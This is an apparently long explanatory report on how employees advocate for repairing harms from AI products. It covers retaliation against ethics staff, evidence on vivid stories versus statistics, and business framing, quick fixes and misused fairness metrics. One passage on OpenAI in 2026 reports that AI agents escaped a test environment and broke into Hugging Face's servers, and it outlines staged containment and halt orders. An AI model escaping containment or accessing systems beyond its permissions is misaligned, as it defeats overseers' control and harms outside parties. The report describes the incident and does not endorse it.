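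Participants believed that people from marginalised groups ran the greatest risk. Ayesha, a Black woman, said that those most committed to the work had often faced discrimination themselves, and she felt obliged to speak up when she saw something terrible. Many participants mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Yet in the survey by Olson and colleagues, respondents from such groups felt more able than others to act on their concerns. Both findings could be true, since those who speak up more often also risk retaliation more often. But neither study measured whether companies punish people from these groups more.

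In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) studied software workers generally, not just ethics staff. In a survey run between May and August 2022, they asked 115 people about any ethical concern they had had at work. They also interviewed 21 of them. Some had tried what the third view recommends. One engineer's manager wanted an app to track employees' locations at all times, although most had installed it on their personal phones. The engineer proposed switching the tracking off whenever someone left the work site. The manager agreed that the company couldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the fix as too much work.

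Another engineer noticed that a system rounded map coordinates in a way that would deny some people insurance. He suggested adding a third answer, besides yes and no, to flag properties near the boundary for another check. The client told him she didn't care. His manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, and he resigned.

Persuasion did succeed in some cases. A company investigated thoroughly when an engineer reported a possible fault in simulations of lifting cranes, because recent accidents had made everyone nervous. A researcher who worried about surveillance moved a project away from identifying people by their faces by arguing that the team was too short-staffed for such a difficult task. The team switched to the easier task of checking whether two pictures showed the same person. In both cases the company had its own reason to agree. The hardest concerns to resolve were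 about a company's whole business. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising his concerns, because he would have been asking the founders to close the company.

Objecting was also easier for people with savings, supportive parents or no dependants. Workers on US employer-sponsored visas may have to leave the country if they lose their job and can't quickly find another. The director of an aid project told one interviewee who had raised a concern about it that the sector was small and that his career in it was pretty much over.

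These participants chose to answer a survey about ethical concerns, so their accounts don't show how common such experiences are. Only one of the 21 interviewees worked at one of the largest technology companies at the time. But people who don't volunteer for such studies can also regret their work. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 developers, in which more than half regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

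### Who feels free to criticise

People sometimes decide not to raise a concern, so it never reaches anyone who could refuse it. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied this with 16 people, who came from three teams at two companies and a group of activists. Each group played a card game called *What Could Go Wrong?* for an hour and a half. Players combine a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a user or event, such as a blind customer, and discuss what might happen. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players about how these conversations differed from those at work.

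At work, the company teams mostly kept to concerns they considered "in scope", which tended to be faults in a particular product that a technical change could fix. When someone brought up the effect of large language models on the climate, colleagues replied that the company had told them to use the models. One woman had heard that she was too negative, and had started saving her disagreements for the issues she felt most strongly about.

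What people said also depended on who was in the room. During the game, one participant talked about worker exploitation and the monitoring software on company laptops, but wouldn't have done so in front of managers. A woman without an engineering background said that when an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she wondered whether she was mistaken instead. During one game, a man told his colleagues for the first time that he had worked on a robot that killed its operator. His team worked on physical systems and often discussed safety.

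Hierarchy doesn't always silence people. One team, whose job was to give ethical guidance on the company's products, played the game with its manager present, and its members said they could speak freely. But we can't tell from four groups playing a game how often hierarchy silences people in real meetings.

People could talk freely during the game because it had no real consequences. One participant had seen in earlier training that people became defensive as soon as the conversation turned to their own projects. The researchers therefore doubted that games would change products directly, though they thought players might find allies for later. This is also a reason to be cautious about Nahar and colleagues' trial of harm stories.

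### What they want instead

Holders of the fourth view propose several remedies, which would each change something different for the five-language assistant.

| Remedy | What it could change |
|---|---|
| Required review early in development | The team has to report the success rate in each language while it still has time to collect better data |
| Power to delay | A reviewer can hold back the launch in language E until the billing check passes its test |
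| Protected reporting | An engineer can tell an outside body about the 71 per cent success rate without losing their job |
| Regulation | The company faces a penalty for ignoring the gap, however persuasive its advocates are |
| Collective action | Engineers refuse together to release the assistant, so the company can't single one out |

Ayesha wanted leaders to require early reviews or audits and to let ethics staff insist on changes before launch. A few participants in the study by Ali and colleagues worked at companies that already required an impact assessment at the start of a project and a committee's approval for any use the assessment classed as sensitive. These participants usually approved of the arrangement. Participants also agreed that regulation would make leaders take the subject seriously, especially if it carried fines, and might settle what counts as fair. But some feared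 crude rules, such as requiring every platform to collect demographic data about its users.

Ali and colleagues recommended better protection for whistleblowers, and warned against relying on individuals instead of collective action and structural reform. Widder, Zhen and colleagues similarly argued that tools for spotting ethical problems do little for people who lack the power to fix them. One of their interviewees said that leaders might give way if they risked losing a large share of their staff. Yet hardly any participants mentioned unions, and one who had tried to organise colleagues had done it alone. At one company, all employees had the right to refuse to work on software for military use, but they had no right to stop the work.

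### OpenAI in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. A company can't easily punish that many people, so a joint letter reduces the risk to each of them. But the letter is still persuasion, and signing it gave employees no decision rights. OpenAI has since adopted some of the letter's language. Its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists "pacing the frontier" among the company's aims and promises concrete proposals soon.

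The company's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn shows that an individual can still lose their job. In July, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe.

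By 2 October OpenAI had dismissed all three. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reported that the researchers then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and that the company responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

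ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

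In their letter, Korbak and colleagues said they had followed the working norms of the time, and that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They also denied being the source of a press leak. They feared that their former colleagues would have to guess what was allowed if conduct that was normal one month could get someone fired the next.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company has good reasons to protect sensitive information, and its written policies may have been stricter than its everyday practice. If the researchers are right, this is the retaliation that the fourth view predicts. Otherwise, the case is weak evidence about retaliation. Either way, staff who work with outside evaluators need to know exactly what they may share and whom to ask. On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew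 of cybersecurity incidents'* that 20 House Democrats had asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced more formal arrangements, under which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols cover disputes, discussions with employees and publication. The three researchers had urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside assessors.

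Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages. During research, the company contains the model in an isolated environment. When staff begin to use the model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. When the public gets access, the company adds protection against misuse. A model must pass a review before it moves between stages. OpenAI can also stop the model output of a training or research job within 35 seconds of a halt order. For holders of the fourth view, the value of these measures depends on who can fail a model or order a halt, and whether that person can do so against the wishes of the company's leaders.

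### Procedure without power

The main objection to the fourth view is that companies can have formal procedures and still ignore the findings. In 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed an applied scientist whose company had defined release procedures. Three months before a product shipped, the scientist was told, "It doesn't matter what you find."

A director at another large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company already reviewed launches and had metrics for them. He said ethical issues rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Outside reviewers also have trouble getting companies to act. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations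 that nobody carried out.

A required review can also turn into a chore. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists between 2021 and 2023 and asked many of them which parts of their work they disliked. The most common answer was the paperwork for releasing a system, which often included an ethics questionnaire. After one machine-learning engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out how to complete the release steps for one product, her colleagues left them to her for every later product. She had a formal role in each release, but the team treated it as clerical work.

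Procedures may even make a company less careful. Metcalf and colleagues draw on Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. By following their procedures for judging risk, engineers and managers at NASA had gradually come to treat warning signs as normal. A team that completes an ethics review may likewise assume it has dealt with the harm. Technology companies also had no clear limit on which losses were intolerable, as NASA did.

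Holders of the fourth view reply that a review without the power to block a product isn't authority. The applied scientist could investigate the product but not stop it, and so was in the same position as any other advocate. This is a fair distinction, but it could also become an excuse, because anyone can say after a failure that the reviewers never had real power. To avoid this, an advocate should ask some practical questions before relying on a review:

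- Can the reviewer fail a product, or only comment on it?
- If a leader overrules the reviewer, does the leader have to sign a written explanation?
- Does the reviewer's pay or promotion depend on the launch?
- Has the review ever stopped a product that leaders wanted to ship?

The minimum success rate for each language shows why the second question matters. It looks like authority because it blocks a release automatically. But if a vice-president can lower it from 70 to 60 per cent the night before launch without having to explain why, it protects customers only when the company has little to lose by following it.

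Authority doesn't make persuasion unnecessary either. Someone has to convince leaders to create the power to block. A reviewer with that power must still recognise the harm, often while knowing less about the product than the team does. Participants in the study by Ali and colleagues thought a checklist was useful mainly because it could alert expert reviewers, who would then have a longer conversation with the team.

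The evidence for the fourth view is also one-sided. The interviews give many examples of persuasion failing, but none of these researchers compared similar products at companies with and without a reviewer who could block a product. Participants who worked under a required review liked it, but they didn't show that it had made products safer.

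## Do vivid examples change decisions or only attention?

People who think vivid examples change decisions assume that a team that feels a harm will act on it. In the trial by Nahar and colleagues, sticky stories held practitioners' attention for longer, but the researchers did not measure whether any product changed. Psychologists have studied whether feelings lead to action for decades, mostly with charity appeals, health campaigns and advertisements.

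### One named child

The best-known evidence is the identifiable victim effect, the finding that people give more to one identified person than to people they know only as a statistic. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports four experiments run around a university in Pennsylvania. Participants received five one-dollar bills for filling in an unrelated survey, then read a letter asking for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Some letters had a picture and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave figures, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Participants returned the letter in a sealed envelope with whatever they wished to give.

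In the first experiment, half of the 121 participants began by reading a note explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Among those who didn't read it, gifts averaged $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 for the statistical victims. Among those who did, gifts averaged $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 for the statistical victims. Learning about the effect reduced gifts to Rokia and left gifts to the statistical victims about the same.

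The third experiment, with 159 people, added a letter that contained both Rokia's story and the statistics. It raised $1.43 on average, compared with $2.38 for the story alone and $1.14 for the statistics alone. In the fourth, 165 people either did some arithmetic or answered questions about their feelings before they read the letter. Those who had done arithmetic gave less to Rokia, but the task made no reliable difference to donations for victims described by statistics. The researchers concluded that calculation reduces sympathy for one person but doesn't create sympathy for many. If they are right, a customer's story will have less effect when it is told in a meeting about a dashboard.

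Later research has cast doubt on the effect. Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis, *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), pooled 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect was reliable mainly under narrow conditions, such as when an appeal included a photograph of a child in poverty who bore little responsibility for the need.

Maier and colleagues then ran a preregistered replication of the Rokia experiments, publishing their plan before they collected data. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists it as a failed replication. The kind of victim explained almost none of the variation in donations (partial η² = 0.000, 95% CI 0.000 to 0.003), compared with about 6 per cent in the first original experiment.

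Maier and colleagues also reanalysed the studies in the meta-analysis, allowing for journals' preference for positive results, and estimated the average correlation at 0.002. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on the Replication Index blog, argues that their statistical method pulls estimates towards zero, so a tiny estimate doesn't by itself show that there is no effect. This criticism is a reason to distrust the reanalysis, but it doesn't explain why the new experiment failed.

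Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) measured feelings and donations separately in the five studies, with 7,996 participants, reported in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*. They asked Americans to imagine that a kindergarten was collecting money for Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. Some participants also saw a photograph of a girl, and some of these read that her name was Laura, that she was four, and that her parents could barely pay for rent and food. Identifying a child strengthened people's feelings but didn't raise how much they were willing to give. In another of the studies, people offered less after reading a bereaved family's letter to a child who had died of cancer than after reading a description of the hospital's work.

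All these donations were hypothetical, and people might behave differently with real money. Still, the result suggests that advocates can visibly upset a team with a harm story without raising the priority of the repair.

### Vivid messages

Persuasion researchers call information "vivid" when it is emotionally interesting, concrete, easy to picture and close to the audience in time or place. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and called the effect of vividness on judgement "weak if existent at all". In two later experiments, people thought vivid messages were more persuasive than plain ones, but the vivid messages did not change their attitudes any more. An advocate whose colleagues praise a presentation as powerful could likewise assume, wrongly, that it changed their minds.

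*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) reached a more favourable result. It combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found that vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. At 0.39, a randomly chosen person who got the vivid message would have a stronger intention than a randomly chosen person who got the plain one about 61 per cent of the time.

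These averages are probably too high. Blondé and Girandola left out studies that reported a non-significant result without the underlying averages, and they used only the lowest and highest levels of vividness from studies that compared several. They also didn't analyse behaviour. In one experiment they describe, vividness worked only when the researchers told people to think the information through. A team with five minutes on a crowded agenda may not think it through.

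Vivid details can also distract people from the argument, which may be why listeners in another experiment agreed less with a concrete version of an editorial than with an abstract one. Someone who hears about David's elevator may remember the television reports and forget that the scheduling system gave low priority to a rarely used elevator.

### Stories compared with statistics

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found that exposure to a story was correlated with beliefs (r = 0.17) and attitudes (r = 0.19) that agreed with it. But their meta-analysis included experiments in which the comparison group read nothing or something unrelated. These experiments show that a story persuades more than no message on the topic, whereas an advocate usually has to choose between telling a story and presenting the facts another way.

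*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) includes only experiments that compared a story with a factual message and tested people both immediately and later. The delay ranged from one day to six months and averaged about two months. The table shows how much more the story influenced people than the factual message did, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Immediately | Later |
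|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Attitudes | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Behaviour | Not measured | 0.15 |

The figure for behaviour is the most relevant to advocates but is based on the least evidence, four studies with 932 people. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.28. Nearly all the research in the meta-analysis concerned health, where a persuaded person can often act alone, for example by booking a cancer screening.

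Other meta-analyses also suggest that the answer depends on the outcome measured. An early one by Allen and colleagues, covering 15 investigations, found statistics slightly more persuasive overall (r = 0.101). *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2014), on health campaigns, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more on intentions. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, likewise found that stories raised intentions to act, as well as the sense of risk. Statistics affected attitudes less consistently, but the effect was stronger when the figures were local. For a product team, the nearest equivalent to a local figure is a failure rate from its own product.

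The evidence on attitudes is mixed, but stories fairly consistently create a stronger intention to act than numbers do. An advocate might therefore use numbers to establish that a harm exists and a story to make people want to repair it. People who intend to repair a harm may still not ship the repair, especially when they need other people's time.

Whether an anecdote or a statistic persuades more also depends on the harm. In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) analysed 61 papers and found that anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for instance because a threat was severe, concerned health or affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, unrelated to health or affected other people. Most harms that advocates raise affect users and not the team, and many are unrelated to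 health. On this evidence, the advocate for the five-language assistant should lead with the 71 per cent success rate. An advocate whose company's chatbot gives patients the wrong dose has a better reason to lead with a patient's story.

### From donors to product teams

A donor in these experiments decides alone, in private, within a few minutes, and gives away a few dollars, whereas a product manager commits several people's time for weeks and has to justify the choice to superiors. The experiments may therefore be weak evidence about product decisions. Some of these differences suggest that vivid examples would affect product managers more than donors, and others suggest they would affect them less.

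A single case probably has less influence on product teams because they compare problems. Moche and colleagues note that people favour one identified victim mostly when they consider each appeal separately, and typically prefer to help more people when they see the options side by side, as they would in a ranked list of work. *The elusive power of the individual victim* found that appeals about one victim were no better than appeals about many at raising donations, support for a policy or willingness to volunteer. It suggests that individual victims may have more influence on people who think less analytically. If so, engineers may be harder to persuade this way than the average donor.

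Stories also persuade partly by absorbing people so deeply that they don't notice the attempt. That is unlikely in a meeting where everyone knows why the advocate has come. In the sticky-story trial, the sceptic spent much of the time disputing the plot.

On the other hand, teams often set priorities weeks after hearing about a problem, and Oschatz and Marker found that the advantage of stories was about as large after two months as it was immediately. A persuaded engineer can also retell a story to a manager who missed the meeting.

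Deadlines may also matter. Small and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which participants decided whether people with AIDS deserved subsidised treatment. When distracted by a second task, both liberals and conservatives were less willing to help patients they blamed for their infection. Without the second task, liberals helped blameworthy and blameless patients equally. A hurried team may similarly decide that customers who write in halting English caused the problem themselves, then reconsider when it has more time. This extrapolates a long way from one experiment, but it is a reason to raise such a harm well before the launch.

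### Risks of using a vivid case

If a team finds one invented detail in an advocate's story ridiculous, it may also doubt the advocate's next measurement, much as Google's developers lost confidence in a tool that gave too many unhelpful warnings. A real complaint is safer. In the delayed tests that Oschatz and Marker analysed, true stories had a significant advantage over factual messages, while fictional stories did not. The two estimates were close (0.11 and 0.08), so this is only weak support for using real cases.

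A single case can also draw effort away from more common or more serious harms. Loewenstein and Small point out that blood donations rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 although hospitals needed no more blood than usual, and a large surplus had to be destroyed. They also suggest that donations after the Indian Ocean tsunami may have reduced giving to survivors of an earthquake in Pakistan some months later. In the five-language example, a moving complaint from a customer who writes in language D could lead engineers to work on that language's 48,000 weekly failures instead of language E's 116,000.

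Repetition may dull the effect, as Nahar and colleagues warned. Oschatz and Marker included only experiments in which people encountered a single story once, so their results can't show how a team would react to repeated stories about harm.

The usual way to address misdirected effort is to pair the case with a count of how often it occurs. The advocate should first rank the harms by frequency and severity, then look for a real person affected by one of the highest-ranked harms. Charities similarly use a poster child to raise money for a general cause.

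Some evidence suggests that including the count could weaken the case. Adding statistics to Rokia's story cut donations by about 40 per cent, and *Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis with 13,259 participants, found that people tend to help less as the number of victims grows. But the first result came from the experiments that Maier and colleagues could not replicate, so it is a poor reason to keep the numbers out of a pitch.

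It may help to ask about one person before asking about a group. In one of their studies, Moche and colleagues asked some participants how much they would give to one child before asking about all 20. These people offered about $90 for the group, compared with $47 from people who were asked only about the group. The method, called unit asking, seems to make people base their answer for the group on the value they have just placed on one person. An advocate could ask a team what it would do for one customer who got a wrong answer about a bill, and then explain that 11,600 of the 116,000 weekly failures in language E are wrong answers about bills. The study didn't test whether unit asking changes how people rank engineering work, but the question is easy to try.

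How the advocate expresses the count matters too. Small and colleagues cite research showing that people respond more to proportions than to absolute numbers, so ten deaths in a village of 200 cause more concern than ten in a country of millions. The assistant's failures in language E are 29 per cent of requests in that language but only about 1 per cent of all requests. The 29 per cent figure will probably get more attention, but the advocate should also give the weekly number so that the team can judge the scale.

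### A trial that would settle the question

The best test would be to randomly assign product teams to hear about a harm with or without a vivid case, then count the mitigations they ship. None of the experiments above did this, and controlled experiments of any kind are scarce in research on responsible AI practice.

Such a trial could work as follows:

1. Independent assessors find one measurable harm in each team's product, so that every team has a real problem to repair.
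2. Every team gets the failure rate, the weekly count and an intervention specification. Withholding news of a harm from some teams would be unethical, and a team without a specification might do nothing simply because it didn't know what to build.
3. A random half of the teams also get one true case of a person the product has hurt. The others get a factual passage of the same length, so that both groups have equally long briefings.
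4. Teams that share a manager or an office go into the same group, because people repeat good stories.
5. After six months, someone who doesn't know which teams got a case checks the release records and counts the teams that have shipped a mitigation to all users. After a year, they check whether it is still running and whether the harm has fallen.
6. The researchers also record how long each team discussed the harm and what other work it postponed.

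If teams given a vivid case talked for longer but shipped no more mitigations than teams without one, the case would have changed only their attention. The record of postponed work would show whether a case had taken effort away from more important work.

The trial would have to be large. If 30 per cent of teams ship a mitigation after the factual briefing, the researchers would need about 190 teams to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 50 per cent. If stories changed product decisions only as much as they changed behaviour in the studies Oschatz and Marker analysed, the share would rise to about 36 per cent, and the trial would need about 1,900 teams. Grouping teams that share a manager would increase the number of teams needed in both cases. Only a very large company, or several companies together, could run the larger trial.

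A smaller company could randomise reports of harm instead of teams. Its tracking system would attach a customer's account of the harm to new reports at random, and the company would later compare how many reports with and without accounts led to a shipped change. One team can handle dozens of reports a year, so the sample would grow quickly. But a team might fix the problems that came with accounts and neglect the others, which would make the accounts look effective even if the team fixed no more problems in total. To detect this, the company could give some teams no accounts and compare the total number of problems fixed by teams with and without them.

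## Do business arguments and quick fixes narrow what gets repaired?

An advocate who presents fixing a harm as a way to save money, or who offers a fix that takes eight days, wins agreement partly by asking for less. Some harms don't suit this approach because they break no law, affect few people or need a repair that makes the product less profitable. Ahlawat and colleagues concluded from their 2023 interviews that companies mostly didn't address such harms. They called the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a team can release.

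### Harms that fit no frame

A product manager who worked mainly on fairness said that if a problem carried no legal risk in the near or medium term, and fixing it would badly hurt the product's results, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today."

A team may repair a harm that carries no legal risk if the repair costs little, and may accept an expensive repair if a lawyer requires it. One applied scientist worked on a generative AI product whose ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs that people might misuse. The product team saw the feature as an exciting selling point and refused to limit it at all. As a compromise, it took the ethics team's cautious advice on other parts of the system. Participants also said that some problems that made the news after generative AI products launched were known beforehand, but nobody had made fixing them a priority.

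Harms to small groups can also go unrepaired. Six of the 26 participants said that work for a small part of the user base was hard to justify, and some worried about how the company would judge their performance if they did it. One engineer wanted to promote better local content to encourage people to take part in civic life, but the product team resisted because this "little sliver of content" would not help it meet its main targets.

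The business case for a repair shrinks with the size of the group it helps, as in the case of the five-language assistant. Suppose it costs $500,000 to raise a language's success rate from 71 to 91 per cent, and each failed request costs $4 in staff time. For language E, with 400,000 requests a week, the repair saves $320,000 a week and pays for itself in less than two weeks. For a rarer language with 4,000 requests a week, it saves $3,200 a week and takes three years to pay for itself. Customers get the same poor service in either language, but a product manager is likely to accept the business case only for language E.

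Framing the work as regulatory compliance narrows it differently. Three participants said much of their team's work had shifted to legal compliance, leaving too few resources for areas such as explaining AI decisions or giving users more control. One, who had worked on explanations before the shift, felt the team was now doing what was right for the company but "not for the people who are actually going to be using these products."

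Compliance can also become mere procedure over time. Ahlawat and colleagues draw on the legal scholars Lauren Edelman and Ari Waldman, who studied how companies respond to discrimination and privacy law. A legislature passes a vague rule, and companies decide what it means by setting up policies and review procedures. Judges first mention these procedures, then treat them as relevant to whether a company complied, and may eventually accept them as compliance. The EU's data protection law, for example, lets a company process personal data for its "legitimate interests" but gives little detail about what those are, so the company's own staff get the first chance to define them. If an advocate presents a harm only as a compliance problem, the company may therefore add a procedure without repairing the harm.

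Deng and colleagues found similar worries about the profit argument. Practitioners in many of the studies they reviewed thought it more likely to produce surface compliance than real change. One 2024 study they cite describes companies that adopted ethical practices selectively, when the practices suited their business incentives.

Some of the narrowing happens before any team refuses a request. Ahlawat and colleagues found that advocates scaled back their requests and projects because they expected product teams to object. An advocate might raise only the ten harms a team is likely to accept and succeed with nine. That advocate would look very persuasive, even though thirty other harms were never raised.

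### Quick fixes

A quick fix is a mitigation that suppresses a symptom but leaves its cause in place. Five participants described companies choosing such fixes to keep a launch on schedule. One such fix, the rushed company-wide list of blocked terms, broke other systems, which suggests nobody had tested it properly.

Another participant described a product team's emergency response to bad publicity and thought product teams would choose such fixes "9 times out of 10" if they didn't involve the people who worked on responsible AI. That is one person's impression, not a measured rate. Such fixes are attractive because a blocklist takes far less time than finding out why a model produces abuse, and it stops the embarrassing output immediately.

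Blocking words can also create a new harm. The same participant warned about companies that manually block or change output containing certain identity terms, which can erase the people those terms describe. Suppose 10,000 conversations a week mention a religious minority and the assistant says something abusive in 200 of them. If the company blocks every conversation that names the group, it eliminates the abuse but also blocks the other 9,800 conversations, in which people might have asked about a festival or looked for a place to worship. A dashboard that counts only abusive answers would show the improvement but not the loss.

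A quick fix can still be the right choice for a while. Blocking the terms for a weekend may protect people from abuse while engineers look for the cause. The billing check for the five-language assistant is also a quick fix, but its specification at least lists what it leaves unrepaired. The greater danger is that a team will close the report once the symptom disappears, because then nobody has a reason to look for the cause.

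### Metrics that excuse a model

Advocates simplify measurements so that teams will act on them, but a team can also use a simple number to justify doing nothing. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023), many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each meant or whether it suited their system. According to Deng and colleagues, the practitioners then used the metrics they had picked to try to justify an unfair model as fair.

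This is possible because fairness metrics can give conflicting results. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay it. A bank that lends to exactly those 90 people satisfies a metric called equal opportunity, because everyone who would repay gets a loan. But it does badly on disparate impact, a metric that compares approval rates, because it approves 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other. A team that calculates both can report whichever looks better. Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2021 to 2025 in which practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits did not understand the difference between these two metrics.

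Practitioners can use tools that explain a model's behaviour to excuse that behaviour. In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists used charts they didn't fully understand to explain away suspicious results. Deng and colleagues found similar misplaced trust in four studies published between 2023 and 2025, so wider use of the tools has not solved the problem. Generative AI may make the problem worse, because practitioners find it hard to define fair output when a model can generate almost anything and it is unclear which groups the model affects.

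A team can misuse a number borrowed from the law. US agencies have long used a four-fifths rule as a rough screen for discrimination in hiring. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80 per cent of the rate for the group selected most often. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise computer scientists for building the rule into popular fairness toolkits without its legal context, which makes a rough screen look like a pass mark.

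The rule would be too lenient for the five-language assistant. The assistant's success rate is 71 per cent in language E and 95 per cent in language A, a ratio of about 75 per cent, so it does not pass. If the team raised language E's rate to 76 per cent, the ratio would be exactly 80 per cent and the assistant would pass. It would still fail on 96,000 requests in language E every week, at nearly five times the failure rate for language A.

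An advocate can reduce the risk by choosing the metric before anyone sees the results and writing down which harm it measures and which it leaves out. The advocate may have to settle this separately with each team. In *Harmful Impacts of ML*, Balayn and Gadiraju found no common standard in what worried developers or how they dealt with it.

### What partial gains can add up to

Many advocates don't see the business argument as a compromise, because they think a team that fixes unfairness as a quality defect is fixing the real problem. They include the eight in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues who equated ethics with quality. Some product managers thought too little ethics work was holding back innovation, because the company had no safe and usable way to release its models. Four people at social media companies looked for ways to make the service fairer while keeping users on the platform,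 or even increasing their engagement.

But harms that fall outside the frame can still be neglected, even when the people using it are sincere. Ahlawat and colleagues cite eight participants for the point that issues outside the usual frames had little chance without a crisis, and four of them were also among the eight who equated ethics with quality. A focus on user experience can even cause harm. At one company, product leaders wanted to cut civic and political content across the board to entertain users better. An information reliability team had to point out that some of this content, including news, had social value.

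An unrepaired harm is not always a failure of ethics. One applied scientist was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should make the final decision, because they also had to consider the model's benefits to users and its cost. A company with limited staff has to leave some problems for later, and starting with the most common ones is often reasonable. Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) interviewed 21 fairness experts about such business constraints for *Pragmatic Fairness*, which says earlier evaluation frameworks often overlook them by assuming idealised conditions.

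Wong, who studied user-experience professionals trying to change their companies from within, defends partial gains more broadly. Wong calls their methods "soft resistance". The professionals promote their own values in business-friendly language, so outside critics may find them timid while their colleagues find them radical. The aim, as Ahlawat and colleagues quote it, is "organizational change that flows upward from everyday actions."

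Several of their examples fit this description. Some release reviews began as voluntary checks, and one participant remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. By the time the checks became compulsory, with support from leaders, the ethics staff had improved the process and teams had got used to it. The engineer's crisis mitigation for sensitive content also led to a broader project.

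Other gains disappeared. Several participants lost their jobs before or after their interviews, and one said a team's work could be "wiped out overnight".

Whether small fixes add up to a larger repair depends on how each one affects later work. The billing check would give the team 2,000 labelled requests in language E, which it could use to test a better model. But the check could also persuade the product manager that the company had dealt with language E. Ahlawat and colleagues give examples of partial gains that grew and of others that were lost, but they didn't follow a set of small fixes to see which was more common.

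### Moral language and business language

Business language narrows the work only if advocates need it, and many employees assume they do. Rice Business, a publication of Rice University's business school, gives the example of a human resources manager who wants a diverse workforce to redress past discrimination but will probably give her superiors a different argument.

In *The money or the morals?* (2019), Mayer, Ashford and colleagues tested this assumption with three field surveys and an experiment. They studied employees who tried to get managers to act on social issues such as the environment, health care and poverty. Overall, they concluded that moral language had the most influence, especially when employees connected it to the organisation's values or mission.

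Michigan Ross' *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money*, an account from Mayer's and Ashford's business school, describes two of the surveys and the experiment:

| Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 141 working adults | Recalled how they had presented a social issue to management, which almost half had done | Most successful when they used moral language and tied the issue to the organisation's mission and values |
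| 88 pairs of employees and managers | Employees reported their arguments; managers rated their persuasiveness and whether the organisation had responded | Moral language that fitted the mission did better than economic language, or moral language alone |
| 170 adults | Imagined supervising at a manufacturer, read moral and business arguments for a green technology, and rated the employee's persuasiveness | The economic argument did better |

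The survey of pairs is more convincing than the first, because the employees weren't judging their own success. But nobody assigned the arguments at random. An employee who can honestly connect an issue to the company's mission may have picked an issue that managers already cared about, which could explain the success as well as the wording does.

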